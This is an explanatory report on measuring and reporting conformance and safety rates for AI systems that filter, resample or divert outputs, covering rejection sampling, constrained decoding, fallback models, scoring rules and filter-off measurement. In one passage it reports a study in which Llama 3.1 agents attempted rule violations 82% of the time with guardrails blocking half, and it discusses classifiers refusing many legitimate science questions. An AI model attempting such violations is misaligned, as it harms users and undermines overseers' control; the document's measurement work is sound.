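# Reporting conformance and safety rates for systems that filter and resample outputs

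## How a filter-and-resample system works, and the rates it produces

A filter-and-resample system is an AI system that checks each output before releasing it and generates another if the check fails. Developers build such systems around language models that must return data in a fixed format, programs that design molecules, and chatbots that must not help with weapons or fraud. The check can be a few lines of code that test whether a file parses, or a second AI model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless.

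The check usually makes the released outputs better, but it also makes any percentage about them ambiguous. If a company reports that 99% of its chatbot's answers are safe, the model may write safe answers 99% of the time, or it may write them 80% of the time while the check catches nearly all the rest. The difference matters a great deal to someone who plans to use the same model without that check or with a different one, though it may not matter to a customer who only sees released answers.

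### The loop from request to answer

The loop starts with a request, such as a customer's question. The generator, the model that proposes outputs, draws one output, which counts as one attempt. The filter then accepts or rejects that output before the system releases anything. An accepted output goes to the user, and the request is finished. If the filter rejects the output, the system discards it and the generator makes another attempt at the same request. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the new output usually differs from the old one.

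Many systems have an attempt limit, which is the maximum number of attempts they make for one request. If all of those attempts fail, the system gives either no answer or a fallback, which is an answer from another model or a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that".

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 workshop paper by Watts and Sokol, describes a system with no attempt limit. Its chatbot worked for an imaginary company and had to keep a password secret. Six language-model checkers voted on each reply, and the chatbot wrote new replies until at least four checkers approved one. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draw random samples, such as a number from a Poisson distribution, and discarded any output that was malformed, empty or outside the possible range. It allowed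 up to five retries, then skipped the run. On tasks about real-world random processes, Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none.

The filter may test something narrower than the requirement, which is what outputs are supposed to satisfy. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote database queries in SQL, and the check enforced valid SQL syntax. The requirement was that the query fetch the right results, which a query with valid syntax can fail to do. Enforcing the syntax step by step raised the share of correct queries only from 53.0% to 56.9%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

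### Where the filter can act

Rejecting whole outputs is the simplest design, but it wastes the most work, because the system discards the entire output even if the only mistake is in the last line. If the generator builds its output piece by piece, the filter can check for mistakes earlier. *GraphAF* (2020) describes a program that builds a molecule one atom and one bond at a time. An atom can carry only so many bonds, a limit known as its valency. After proposing a bond, the program adds up the bonds on the two atoms it joins. If either total is too high, the program rejects only that bond and samples another, keeping the rest of the molecule.

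Constrained decoding applies the same idea to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding then removes the tokens that would break a formal rule. In the notation of Lipkin and colleagues, p₀(x) is the model's own probability for token x, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The system picks each allowed token with probability p₀(x)/Z. Drawing tokens from the model until an allowed one turns up gives exactly the same probabilities and takes 1/Z draws on average.

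Constrained decoding applies a rule at each step, which can distort the output. For example, a model limited to words of at most five letters can obey the rule at every step and still write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which has no sensible continuation. Rejecting whole outputs avoids this distortion because it preserves the generator's relative probabilities for all valid outputs. Two systems with the same rule and generator can therefore release quite different mixtures of text if they use different methods. A system that rejects whole outputs can also log its failures. Constrained decoding prevents the forbidden text from appearing, so measuring how often the model would have broken the rule requires running it again without the constraint.

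Repair after generation keeps the flawed output and edits it. *MoFlow* (2020) generates a whole molecule at once and then checks the valency of every atom. Where an atom has too many bonds, the program weakens the strongest by one step (for instance, from a double bond to a single bond). It repeats this until no violations remain, then returns the largest connected piece. The result is valid by this rule but may differ from the molecule the model proposed. In *OnFail Actions*, part of the documentation for the Guardrails AI software library, a filter for toxic language catches the output "damn you!" and the automatic fix returns "you!", which passes the filter but is not a good reply.

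Repair differs from training a model to make fewer mistakes. *Flowette* (2026), another molecule generator, is trained with a penalty for atoms with too many bonds. The penalty changes the generator, so its benefit remains when the filter is off.

Another option is to tell the generator what went wrong. Modular's *Structured outputs*, a vendor's handbook page, describes the usual procedure for data formats: a software library validates the response, sends the model the details of any error, and repeats until the output passes or the retries run out. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (Yu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a workflow where a language model wrote parts of a program that searches for the best settings in costly experiments. Each stage allowed at most three attempts. Of 45 runs, 36 (80.0%) needed no repair,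 and all 45 passed after retries. With the model's reasoning effort set to low, 24 of 45 runs (53.3%) needed no repair and 44 (97.8%) passed after retries. All four percentages come from the same verifier that triggered the retries, so they measure how often the output passed its checks and don't show how often the program was correct.

Re-prompting a model after a format error does not always fix the error. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) asked eight language models to choose exactly two words from a list. The first pass was deterministic, so repeating the same prompt would have produced the same answer. The researchers instead sent a repair prompt that restated the rules, and then up to five more prompts with random sampling switched on. Before these retries, between 62.3% and 96.9% of each model's trials were in the right format. Afterward, the share was between 96.3% and 99.0%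 for seven of the eight models, but Mistral-7B-Instruct rose only from 81.8% to 86.8%. When a system re-prompts, later attempts answer a different prompt from the first, so there is no reason to expect the same failure rate in each round.

Finally, a filter can act on the request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the common chatbot layout, in which one filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another checks the response before it reaches the user. When the prompt filter blocks a request, the model produces no output to judge. The system can then refuse or pass the request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the safety classifiers on several Claude models can decline a request before the model produces any output or while it is responding. A developer can list up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order,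 and the response identifies the model that answered. If every model declines, the system returns a refusal. When a biology request triggers a classifier on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the user to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Models also decline some requests themselves, without a classifier. Anthropic labels both kinds of event "refusal", and a separate field identifies the classifier if one was involved.

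Safety filters in control engineering also switch to a fallback instead of resampling. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) gives the field's standard definition of a safety filter: a monitor that scores each proposed action, an intervention scheme, and a fallback policy. If the score is above zero, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy's action replaces it.

The same check can be used in several of these designs. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven possible responses to a failed check, including asking the model again, fixing the output, deleting only the field that failed, returning nothing, and logging the failure but releasing the output unchanged. Readers who know that a product "has a toxicity filter" therefore know very little about its outputs until they learn which action the developer chose.

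### What each rate describes

A rate can describe the generator, the filter, or the service that a user receives.

The relevant figure for the generator is the unenforced rate, the share of its outputs that meet the requirement when no filter acts on them.

A filter can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of violating outputs that the filter accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of conforming outputs that it rejects. These rates have different denominators, so adding them does not give an overall error rate.

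The service also needs two figures. The enforced rate is the share of released outputs that meet the requirement, as judged by an independent check, meaning a test that played no part in choosing which outputs the system released. The delivery rate is the share of requests that end in a released output from the named model. If Opus 5 answers a request sent to Fable 5, the answer does not count towards Fable 5's delivery rate. A system can achieve a high enforced rate by answering very few requests, but its delivery rate will then be low.

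The last rate is the filter pass rate, the share of outputs that the filter accepts. Across all attempts, it depends on both the quality of the generator and the strictness of the filter. Among released outputs, it is 100% by construction, provided that every output must pass the filter before release.

A generator's violation rate can be much higher than that of the service built on it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, and recorded both what they tried to do and what happened. In one set of conditions, Llama 3.1 tried to break the rules at a rate of 82%, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41% because guardrails blocked half of the attempts. Someone who saw only the 41% rate would underestimate by half how often the model tried to break the rules.

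### A thousand requests

To see how the rates are related, suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. Its generator violates the requirement in 10% of attempts, its filter has a miss rate of 5% and a false-rejection rate of 2%, and its attempt limit is 3.

In the first round, the generator makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 conform and 100 violate. The filter wrongly rejects 18 (2%) of the conforming outputs and accepts the other 882. It rejects 95 of the violating outputs and wrongly accepts the other 5. The system releases 887 outputs, 5 of them violating, and sends 113 requests back for another attempt.

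Assume that later attempts fail as often as first ones, and that the filter makes its errors at the same rates throughout. After at most three attempts per request, the final figures are these:

| Rate | What it compares | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced rate | Conforming outputs among all outputs, with no filter acting | Generator | 90% |
| Miss rate | Accepted outputs among violating ones | Filter | 5% |
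| False-rejection rate | Rejected outputs among conforming ones | Filter | 2% |
| Filter pass rate, all attempts | Accepted outputs among all attempts | Generator and filter together | 88.7% |
| Filter pass rate, released outputs | Accepted outputs among released ones | The release rule | 100% |
| Enforced rate | Conforming outputs among released ones, by an independent check | Service | 99.4% |
| Delivery rate | Requests that end in a released output from the named model | Service | 99.9% |

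An advertisement for this system could truthfully claim 90%, 99.4%, 99.9% or 100%, because each figure measures something different. A developer who wants to use the model elsewhere without the filter needs the 90%. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the 99.4%, and the 99.9% is the chance that the user gets an answer. The 100% means that the system released nothing the filter had rejected.

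The counts that Watts and Sokol published for their password chatbot are enough to calculate the same rates for a real system. The chatbot wrote 1,137 replies. The checkers rejected 137, one of them wrongly, and accepted 1,000, of which 32 were unsafe, so the enforced rate was 96.8%. The checkers caught 136 unsafe replies and missed 32, for a total of 168, so the unenforced rate was about 85% and the miss rate was about 19%. (In an earlier sample of 50 replies without checkers, 11 were unsafe, or 22%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.) The filter pass rate over all attempts was 88.0%, almost the same as in the made-up system. But 3.2% of released outputs were violations, compared with 0.6% in the made-up system, because these checkers missed violations nearly four times as often.

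## Choose what to count: requests, attempts, refusals and substitute answers

The password chatbot that Watts and Sokol tested released 32 unsafe replies, which is 3.2% of the 1,000 replies it released and 2.8% of the 1,137 it wrote. The two figures are close because the checkers rejected few replies. When a system retries or refuses often, the choice of denominator can change the rate severalfold. The rate also depends on how the evaluator scores requests that never received an ordinary answer.

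### Four denominators

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests in 200 sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation with a user. Its generator makes 1,500 attempts. The system releases 800 outputs and leaves the other 200 requests unanswered. An independent check finds 8 violations among the released outputs, each in a different session.

| Denominator | Calculation | Violation rate | Question it answers |
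|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 / 1,500 | 0.53% | How often does an attempt become a released violation? |
| Requests | 8 / 1,000 | 0.80% | How often does a request end in a violation? |
| Released outputs | 8 / 800 | 1.00% | How often is an answer that arrives a violation? |
| Sessions | 8 / 200 | 4.00% | How often does a session contain at least one violation? |

The rate per attempt can fall without any benefit to users. If the filter rejected more often and the generator needed 3,000 attempts to release the same 800 outputs, the rate would halve to 0.27%, but users would see the same eight violations. Similarly, a system can lower its rate per request by answering fewer requests. Dividing by released outputs avoids both problems, but it doesn't show that a fifth of the requests went unanswered.

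Attempts are a natural denominator for the generator's own failures, but retries distort the rate by counting hard requests more than once. Suppose 90 of 100 requests always succeed on the first attempt and the other 10 always fail, with a limit of five attempts per request. The generator makes 140 attempts and fails on 50 of them, or 36%, even though it can handle 90% of the requests. Counting only first attempts gives 10%, the right failure rate for that mix of requests.

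A rate per session can't be converted into a rate per request without more information. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safety classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If a session has k requests and each triggers a classifier independently with probability p, the share of sessions with at least one trigger is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten requests per session, a trigger rate of 0.5% per request would affect 4.9% of sessions. But triggers probably cluster by topic. A biologist might trigger the classifier on nearly every question and a lawyer on none, so the average would be a poor estimate of either person's rate.

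### Requests without an ordinary answer

A request can also end when the model refuses, a classifier blocks the request, the attempts or time run out, or a fallback model answers. An evaluator can count such an outcome as a failure or a success, exclude it from the calculation, or report it in a separate column, and this choice changes what the reported rate measures.

| Outcome | Count as failure | Count as success | Exclude | Separate column |
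|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | How often does a user get a correct answer? | How often does the model avoid giving a harmful answer? | How accurate is the model when it answers? | How often does the model refuse? |
| Block by a classifier | How often does a user with no fallback get a correct answer? | How often does the service withhold a harmful answer? | How accurate is the model on requests that the classifier lets through? | How many requests does the classifier stop? |
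| Attempts exhausted | How often does the system deliver a conforming output within its attempt limit? | How often does the system avoid releasing a violation? | How good are the outputs that the system releases? | How often does the attempt limit run out? |
| Timeout | How often does the system succeed in the time allowed? | How often does the system avoid releasing a violation? | How accurate are the runs that finish? | How many runs might a longer time limit help? |
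| Fallback answer | How much does the named model achieve alone, behind its filter? | How well does the whole service perform, if the fallback's answer is correct? | How accurate is the named model on tasks it completes itself? | How much of the work does the fallback model do? |

Counting a refusal as a success makes sense only when refusing is acceptable. A refusal is the desired response to a request for help with a cyberattack, but it loses a mark on a chemistry exam. A test set that mixes harmful and harmless requests needs a separate rate for each kind, because a model that refused everything would score 50% on an even mixture.

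A safety rate for a whole service also has to include answers from any fallback model. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Fable 5 ran in a mode that blocked flagged responses instead of passing them to Claude Opus 4.8, and it made no progress on the tasks. That result describes only Fable 5 behind its classifiers. An ordinary user whose request triggered the classifiers would have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

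Timeouts and exhausted attempts depend on limits that the evaluator or developer sets. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tested AI agents on long professional tasks and stopped each run after five hours. Overall, 3.8% of runs hit that limit, but the share ranged from about 1% to 5.7% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Excluding those runs would most benefit the harness that timed out most often. Abaskohi and colleagues, in their test of random sampling, excluded any run that exhausted its attempts. That suits a study of the samples a model produces, but a developer who needs a sample every time would have to count the excluded runs as failures.

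### How outside evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Several organisations tested Fable 5 in the same month and scored its refusals differently. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the response to a flagged request depended on how the evaluator reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5. The API, which software developers use, returned a refusal unless the evaluator had switched on the fallback.

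Two equations relate the possible scores. Let f be the share of tasks on which the fallback model acted, and q the share of those tasks that passed. Let S be the strict score, which counts every one of those tasks as a failure. The blended score B, which credits the fallback's successes, and the untouched score U, which leaves out every task the fallback model touched, are then:

B = S + f × q

U = S / (1 − f)

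Artificial Analysis (2026) published blended scores and named Opus 4.8 as the fallback model beside the results. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9, and the fallback acted on about 8% of tasks. That rate is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, which is a share of customers' sessions rather than of test tasks, many of them scientific.

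On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, Fable 5's blended score was 53%, and the fallback was used on 9% of questions. Artificial Analysis gave no strict score, but by the first equation S was between 44%, if Opus 4.8 answered all the diverted questions correctly, and 53%, if it answered none correctly. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole test. If it did about as well on the diverted questions, Fable 5's strict score was about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

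Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, calculated both kinds of score. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched on the fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The strict scores, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, count refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% under strict scoring, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its overall Vals Index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

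The two GPQA scores also show roughly how many questions Fable 5 refused, if both come from the same run. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference of 37.62 percentage points, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.62% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. The overall index changed by just 0.22 points even though Fable 5 refused about 40% of the science questions, so anyone planning to use a model for science should look at the science score.

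Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an evaluation of the next version, later reported the counts that make these calculations exact. It used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, named for the work of keeping online services running, they assisted 195 of 262 tasks. The blended score of 22.90% corresponds to 60 passes, and the strict score of 10.69% to 28. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%), while the assisted runs passed 32 of 195 (16.4%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the fallbacks assisted only 23 of 267 tasks, and the choice between blended and strict scores mattered much less.

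| Model and test | Blended score | Strict score | Untouched score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89% to 100% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |

The strict score is harsh on long tasks because it gives the named model no credit even when a fallback model did only part of the work. The blended score errs the other way by crediting the named model with work that another model did.

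Error bars don't account for the choice of what to count. Vals AI gave the SRE Bench score a standard error of 2.60 points, which reflects the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of tasks, but changing the scoring rule moved the score by 12.21 points. Vals AI's *Methodology* explains in detail how the company calculates standard errors but sets no general rule for refusals or fallbacks.

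Even a small effect can change a ranking. The strict rule lowered Fable 5.1's Vals Index score by 1.02 points, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On 16 November 2026, Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) showed the top three models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, within 0.86 points of each other. If the strict rule lowered Fable 5.2's score by the same amount as Fable 5.1's and left the other two unchanged, Fable 5.2 would drop from first to third.

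Scores of this kind also need a date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers. The original release of Fable 5 scored 69.67% on a set of debugging tasks. After the re-release, Mercor, another evaluator, measured 50.33% on the same tasks.

### Why untouched tasks are a selected sample

Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the diverted tasks. The composite was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%.

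A composite of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted, yet the same article says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If 35% had been diverted, the composite would have been 21.0%. The 35% may count something else, such as every task that a classifier flagged, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

The 22.8% figure covers only the tasks that the classifiers left untouched, so it should not be read as Fable 5's true ability without them. The classifiers diverted tasks by topic, including many science questions, so the untouched tasks contain less science than the full test. A model that was unusually good at biology would lose the tasks on which it had the greatest advantage.

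Longer tasks are also more likely to trigger a classifier. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of triggering one, whatever the topic. A 10-step task would remain untouched 90% of the time, and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The untouched group would then have a larger share of short tasks than the full set, and short tasks are often easier.

The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.8 may be weaker than Fable 5, or the diverted tasks may be harder for any model. The same explanations could also account for the much larger gap on SRE Bench, 41.8% against 16.4%.

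A third model's results on the same two groups can help separate these explanations. The article reports a 23.8% pass rate for GPT-5.5 in its comparison with Fable 5's untouched tasks. If that figure covers only those tasks, GPT-5.5's overall rate of 24.0% implies that it passed 24% to 25% of the diverted ones. In that case, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5, and the Fable–Opus combination's lower score on them would probably reflect the switch to Opus 4.8. This evidence is weak, because Sun and colleagues put the full public set at 152 tasks, which makes the gap between GPT-5.5 and the combination on diverted tasks only two to four tasks.

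An evaluator who reports an untouched score should therefore give the scores of all the compared models on the same untouched tasks. It also helps to run the fallback model alone on the whole test and report its score for each group of tasks. If it does equally well on both groups, difficulty is less likely to explain the gap.

### When a filter blocks nearly everything

The choice between excluding blocked items and counting them as failures has its most extreme effect in *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026). Each of the test's 600 items hides a logic puzzle in a set of invented documents, such as shipping records and hotel receipts. The headline measure is how often a model completes the task when no question is stated, but the main table ranks models by a secondary measure, fact F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for recovering the puzzle's facts without adding false ones. Content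 filters blocked 585 of the 600 items for Claude Fable 5.1, and a connection failure removed one more. On the 14 it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

Eisner writes that the rows for heavily filtered models are lower bounds and that he doesn't rank them as zeros. But his main table averages over all 600 items, which has the same effect as giving each blocked item a zero. Fable 5.1 comes last of 25 models with 0.023. Perfect answers to all 14 of its unblocked items would have earned only 14/600, or 0.0233. Its row also lists 1.7% for completed tasks and 71.4% for "earned decisions", which is consistent with ten successes out of 600 items and out of 14.

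Eisner also gives separate counts for filtered items, connection failures, invalid answers and answered items, so readers can divide by answered items instead. Doing so raises Claude Fable 5's score from 0.625 to about 0.95 and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.906 to about 0.99. Astra then ranks above GPT-6 Sol, which answered all 600 items and leads the main table with 0.966.

But this second ranking isn't fair either. GPT-6 Astra lost 50 items to connection failures, which rose sharply at the hardest level, so excluding them gives it an easier test than GPT-6 Sol took. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 items that stated the puzzle in formal notation but only some of those written as prose, so its average over answered items leaves out one of the test's three conditions. Fable 5.1's 14 answers show that it can solve such puzzles, including several of the hardest, but they are too few and too heavily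 selected to estimate how often it would solve the other 586.

### Tools that decline a request in advance

The same problem arises with software that enforces data formats. Developers often want a language model to return JSON, a common text format for data, and describe the fields they need in a schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested tools that use constrained decoding to make a model follow them. Some tools reject schemas with features they don't support.

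Geng and colleagues define three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a tool processes without rejecting them or crashing. Empirical coverage is the share for which the tool produced output that met the schema in the experiment. True coverage is the share for which the tool's constraints allow every valid output and block every invalid one. True coverage is the ideal measure, but most schemas allow infinitely many outputs, so a finite test can only approximate it. One compliant output doesn't prove that the tool would have blocked an invalid one, since the model may have followed the schema unaided.

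They also calculate a compliance rate:

Compliance rate = empirical coverage / declared coverage

This rate leaves out the schemas that a tool declines. On GitHub Hard, a set of 1,240 long schemas, OpenAI's structured-output service had a compliance rate of 100%, but it accepted only 9% of the schemas. Guidance, an open-source tool, had a compliance rate of 69% and accepted 60%, so it produced compliant output for 41% of all the schemas. A developer with a long schema of this kind would be more likely to get usable output from Guidance, despite its lower compliance rate. (The comparison is rough, because Guidance ran with a small Llama model and OpenAI's service with a proprietary one.)

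Timeouts also affect the compliance rate. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate the output, and counted anything slower as a failure. The open-source tool Outlines had low compliance rates mainly because it ran out of time during generation. Some schema features took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes, so someone running a job overnight might see a much higher rate.

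The researchers compared speed using only schemas that every tool could process. Tools with low coverage tend to accept shorter and simpler schemas, which are faster to process, so averaging over whatever each tool accepted would have favored the tools that declined the most. The same restriction works for accuracy, but the result then applies only to schemas that every tool can process.

### Risk–coverage curves

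Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. Researchers describe such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system answers a larger or smaller share of requests.

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, sets a threshold, and treats every answer below it as declined. Each threshold gives one point. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 10 errors in its 500 most confident answers, 30 in the next 300, and 80 in the last 200:

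| Questions answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |

A report could give this model's accuracy as 98% if it answers half the questions, or 88% if it answers all of them. A second model with 92% accuracy on all 1,000 questions would look worse next to the 98% figure, even though it makes fewer errors when both models answer every question. The two models need to be compared at the same coverage. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at an expected risk of 12%, however many questions the model declined.

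A safety classifier declines requests that look dangerous, which aren't necessarily the ones the model would get wrong. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 answered between 56% and 62% of the questions itself, with a risk between 0% and 11%. Opus 4.8 answered the rest, so the service covered all the questions, with a risk of 6.8%. These figures don't show whether the classifier removed the questions Fable 5 would probably have got wrong or simply the biology and chemistry questions.

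The JSON results give one point per tool, with declared coverage as the coverage and the share of accepted schemas that failed as the risk. These are the figures that Geng and colleagues obtained on 125 schemas from the Washington Post, using the same Llama model with each tool:

| Tool | Coverage | Risk | Compliant outputs among all schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 86% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama.cpp | 97% | 3% | 94% |
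| XGrammar | 85% | 25% | 64% |
| Outlines | 97% | 77% | 22% |

Guidance is better than XGrammar on both measures. The choice between Guidance and Llama.cpp depends on how much worse a bad output is than no output. For every 100 schemas, Guidance declines 14, while Llama.cpp declines 3 and fails on another 3. If a failed output is c times as bad as a declined schema, the total harm is 14 for Guidance and 3 + 3c for Llama.cpp, so Guidance is better when c is above about 3.7. A developer whose program detects bad files and carries on would probably prefer Llama.cpp, while one whose program might silently corrupt a database would prefer Guidance.

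## Measure the model with the filter switched off

Coverage and compliance rates describe a model together with the tool that filters its outputs. An evaluator needs the unenforced rate to learn what the model does unaided. Developers can get this rate by logging the model's first attempts or by running the model again without the filter.

### First-attempt logs and filter-off runs

To keep a first-attempt log, the developer runs the system as usual but saves the first output for each request before the filter acts on it. An independent check then grades every saved output, and the calculation excludes retries.

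In a filter-off run, the evaluator disables the filter, sends the same requests to the same model, and grades whatever comes back.

Either way, the grader has to look at outputs the filter would accept as well as those it would reject. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the filter rejected 113 first attempts, so its own records suggest a violation rate of 11.3%. The true rate was 10%, because the filter rejected 18 good outputs and missed 5 bad ones. If grading is expensive, the evaluator can grade a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size:

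Violation rate = (887 × share of violations among accepted + 113 × share of violations among rejected) / 1,000

Manufacturers have long used a similar figure called first-pass yield, the share of units that pass inspection without rework. If 80 of 100 units pass the first time, 15 pass after repairs and 5 are scrapped, the final yield is 95% but the first-pass yield is 80%. A manager who saw only the final yield would not know that a fifth of the units failed at first. The share of runs in Yu and colleagues' workflow that needed no repair is also a first-pass figure, but it is a filter pass rate, which equals the unenforced rate only if the verifier's false passes and false failures cancel out.

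### When the two methods disagree

Both methods give the same result on average for a chatbot that answers single questions and has a filter that reads only finished replies, because the filter has not acted when the model writes its first attempt. In other systems the results can differ a lot.

A filter on requests is the simplest case. Suppose it blocks 100 of 1,000 requests, and the model would have violated the requirement on 40 of those and on 18 of the other 900. The log contains no first attempts for the blocked requests, so the violation rate calculated from it is 18/900, or 2.0%. With the filter off, the rate is 58/1,000, or 5.8%. The 2.0% figure is accurate for requests that get through the filter, but much too low for someone who plans to use the model without it.

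In long conversations and agent tasks, the filter also changes the situations the model faces, because each step depends on the one before. If a filter stops an agent from deleting a folder, the agent's next action starts with the folder intact. The log therefore records how the model behaves in situations the filter has kept safe. With the filter off, early mistakes can lead to later ones, and the violation rate may be much higher.

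Switching off a filter can also change other parts of the system. For example, a structured-output feature may add the required format to the prompt, so disabling the feature also removes those instructions. The model then fails because it wasn't told what format to produce. The evaluator should restore the same instructions before running the model without the filter.

A first-attempt log can also contain incomplete replies, because some classifiers stop a reply while the model is still writing it. A grader can't tell how the rest would have gone. Running the model with the filter off avoids this problem, but for dangerous requests the run should take place in an isolated test, with no users or real tools connected.

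### Filters that act before the output is finished

Constrained decoding and GraphAF's bond check both intervene during generation, so they leave no complete, unfiltered output to save. Grading what the model would have produced alone requires a separate run with the filter switched off.

Step-by-step records can still show how often the unfiltered model would obey the specific rule that the filter enforces. Until the first rejection, a filtered run follows the same probabilities as an unfiltered one. So if later steps can't undo a violation, the share of outputs completed without any rejection estimates that rate.

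The share of steps that the filter rejects is much smaller than the share of outputs that would fail without it. Suppose a molecule takes 25 bonding decisions and the model gets each one right with probability 98.5%. The chance of getting all of them right is 0.985²⁵, or about 69%, so the model fails on about 31% of molecules even though it gets only 1.5% of decisions wrong.

Constrained decoding has no rejections to count, but the software could record Z, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step. The unenforced rate for the rule is then an average over many constrained outputs:

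Unenforced rate = average of (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

If Z was 0.9 at one step, 0.8 at another and 1 everywhere else, that output contributes 0.72. The formula works because constrained decoding makes each allowed output more likely by a factor of 1/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ), and multiplying by the Z values cancels that factor. Runs that reach a dead end count as zero. The estimate can be unstable when a few outputs have much larger products than the rest, so it needs a large sample.

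Both shortcuts cover only the rule the filter enforces. If a database query must return the right results, the evaluator needs the whole unconstrained query, which only a filter-off run provides.

### When an outsider can't switch the filter off

Customers and outside evaluators often cannot access the model without its filter, but they can still measure the enforced rate and the delivery rate. If the service reports its blocks, they can also calculate bounds on the unenforced rate.

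Suppose a service answers 900 of 1,000 requests and blocks the other 100. An independent check finds violations in 9 of the answers. If none of the blocked requests would have led to a violation, the model's own violation rate is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them would have, the rate is 109/1,000, or 10.9%. These limits assume one attempt per request. They don't hold if the service retries without telling the customer, because a released answer may then be the model's third attempt.

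Some filters are optional. A customer can usually leave a structured-output feature off, describe the format in the prompt and count how many replies comply. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own computers without the provider's filters. To test a closed model without its safety classifiers, outsiders depend on the provider, which can give selected testers a version with the classifiers off or publish its own figure. OpenAI published an unfiltered figure for data formats, reporting a rate of 93%.

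An evaluator who cannot test the model with the filter off should name the whole service in the results table. For example, the table should list "Claude Fable 5 behind Anthropic's classifiers", because "Claude Fable 5" alone suggests that the evaluator tested the model without them.

### Validity without correction

In molecule generation, validity is the share of generated molecules that obey basic chemical rules, chiefly the valency limit. Many programs enforce that limit, so by convention researchers also report validity with enforcement switched off.

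*GraphAF* reports validity with and without the bond check for 10,000 molecules generated by a model trained on ZINC250k, a collection of about 250,000 drug-like molecules. Validity was 100% with the check and 68% without it. On two other collections, QM9 and MOSES, validity was again 100% with the check, and was 67% and 71% without it.

The same comparison includes three older programs. In its main validity column, GCPN and MolecularRNN, which check bonds as they go, both have 100%, while GraphNVP, which has no check, has 42.6%. Without their checks, GCPN falls to 20% and MolecularRNN to 65%. GraphNVP therefore produces valid molecules unaided about twice as often as GCPN, although the main column makes it look far worse.

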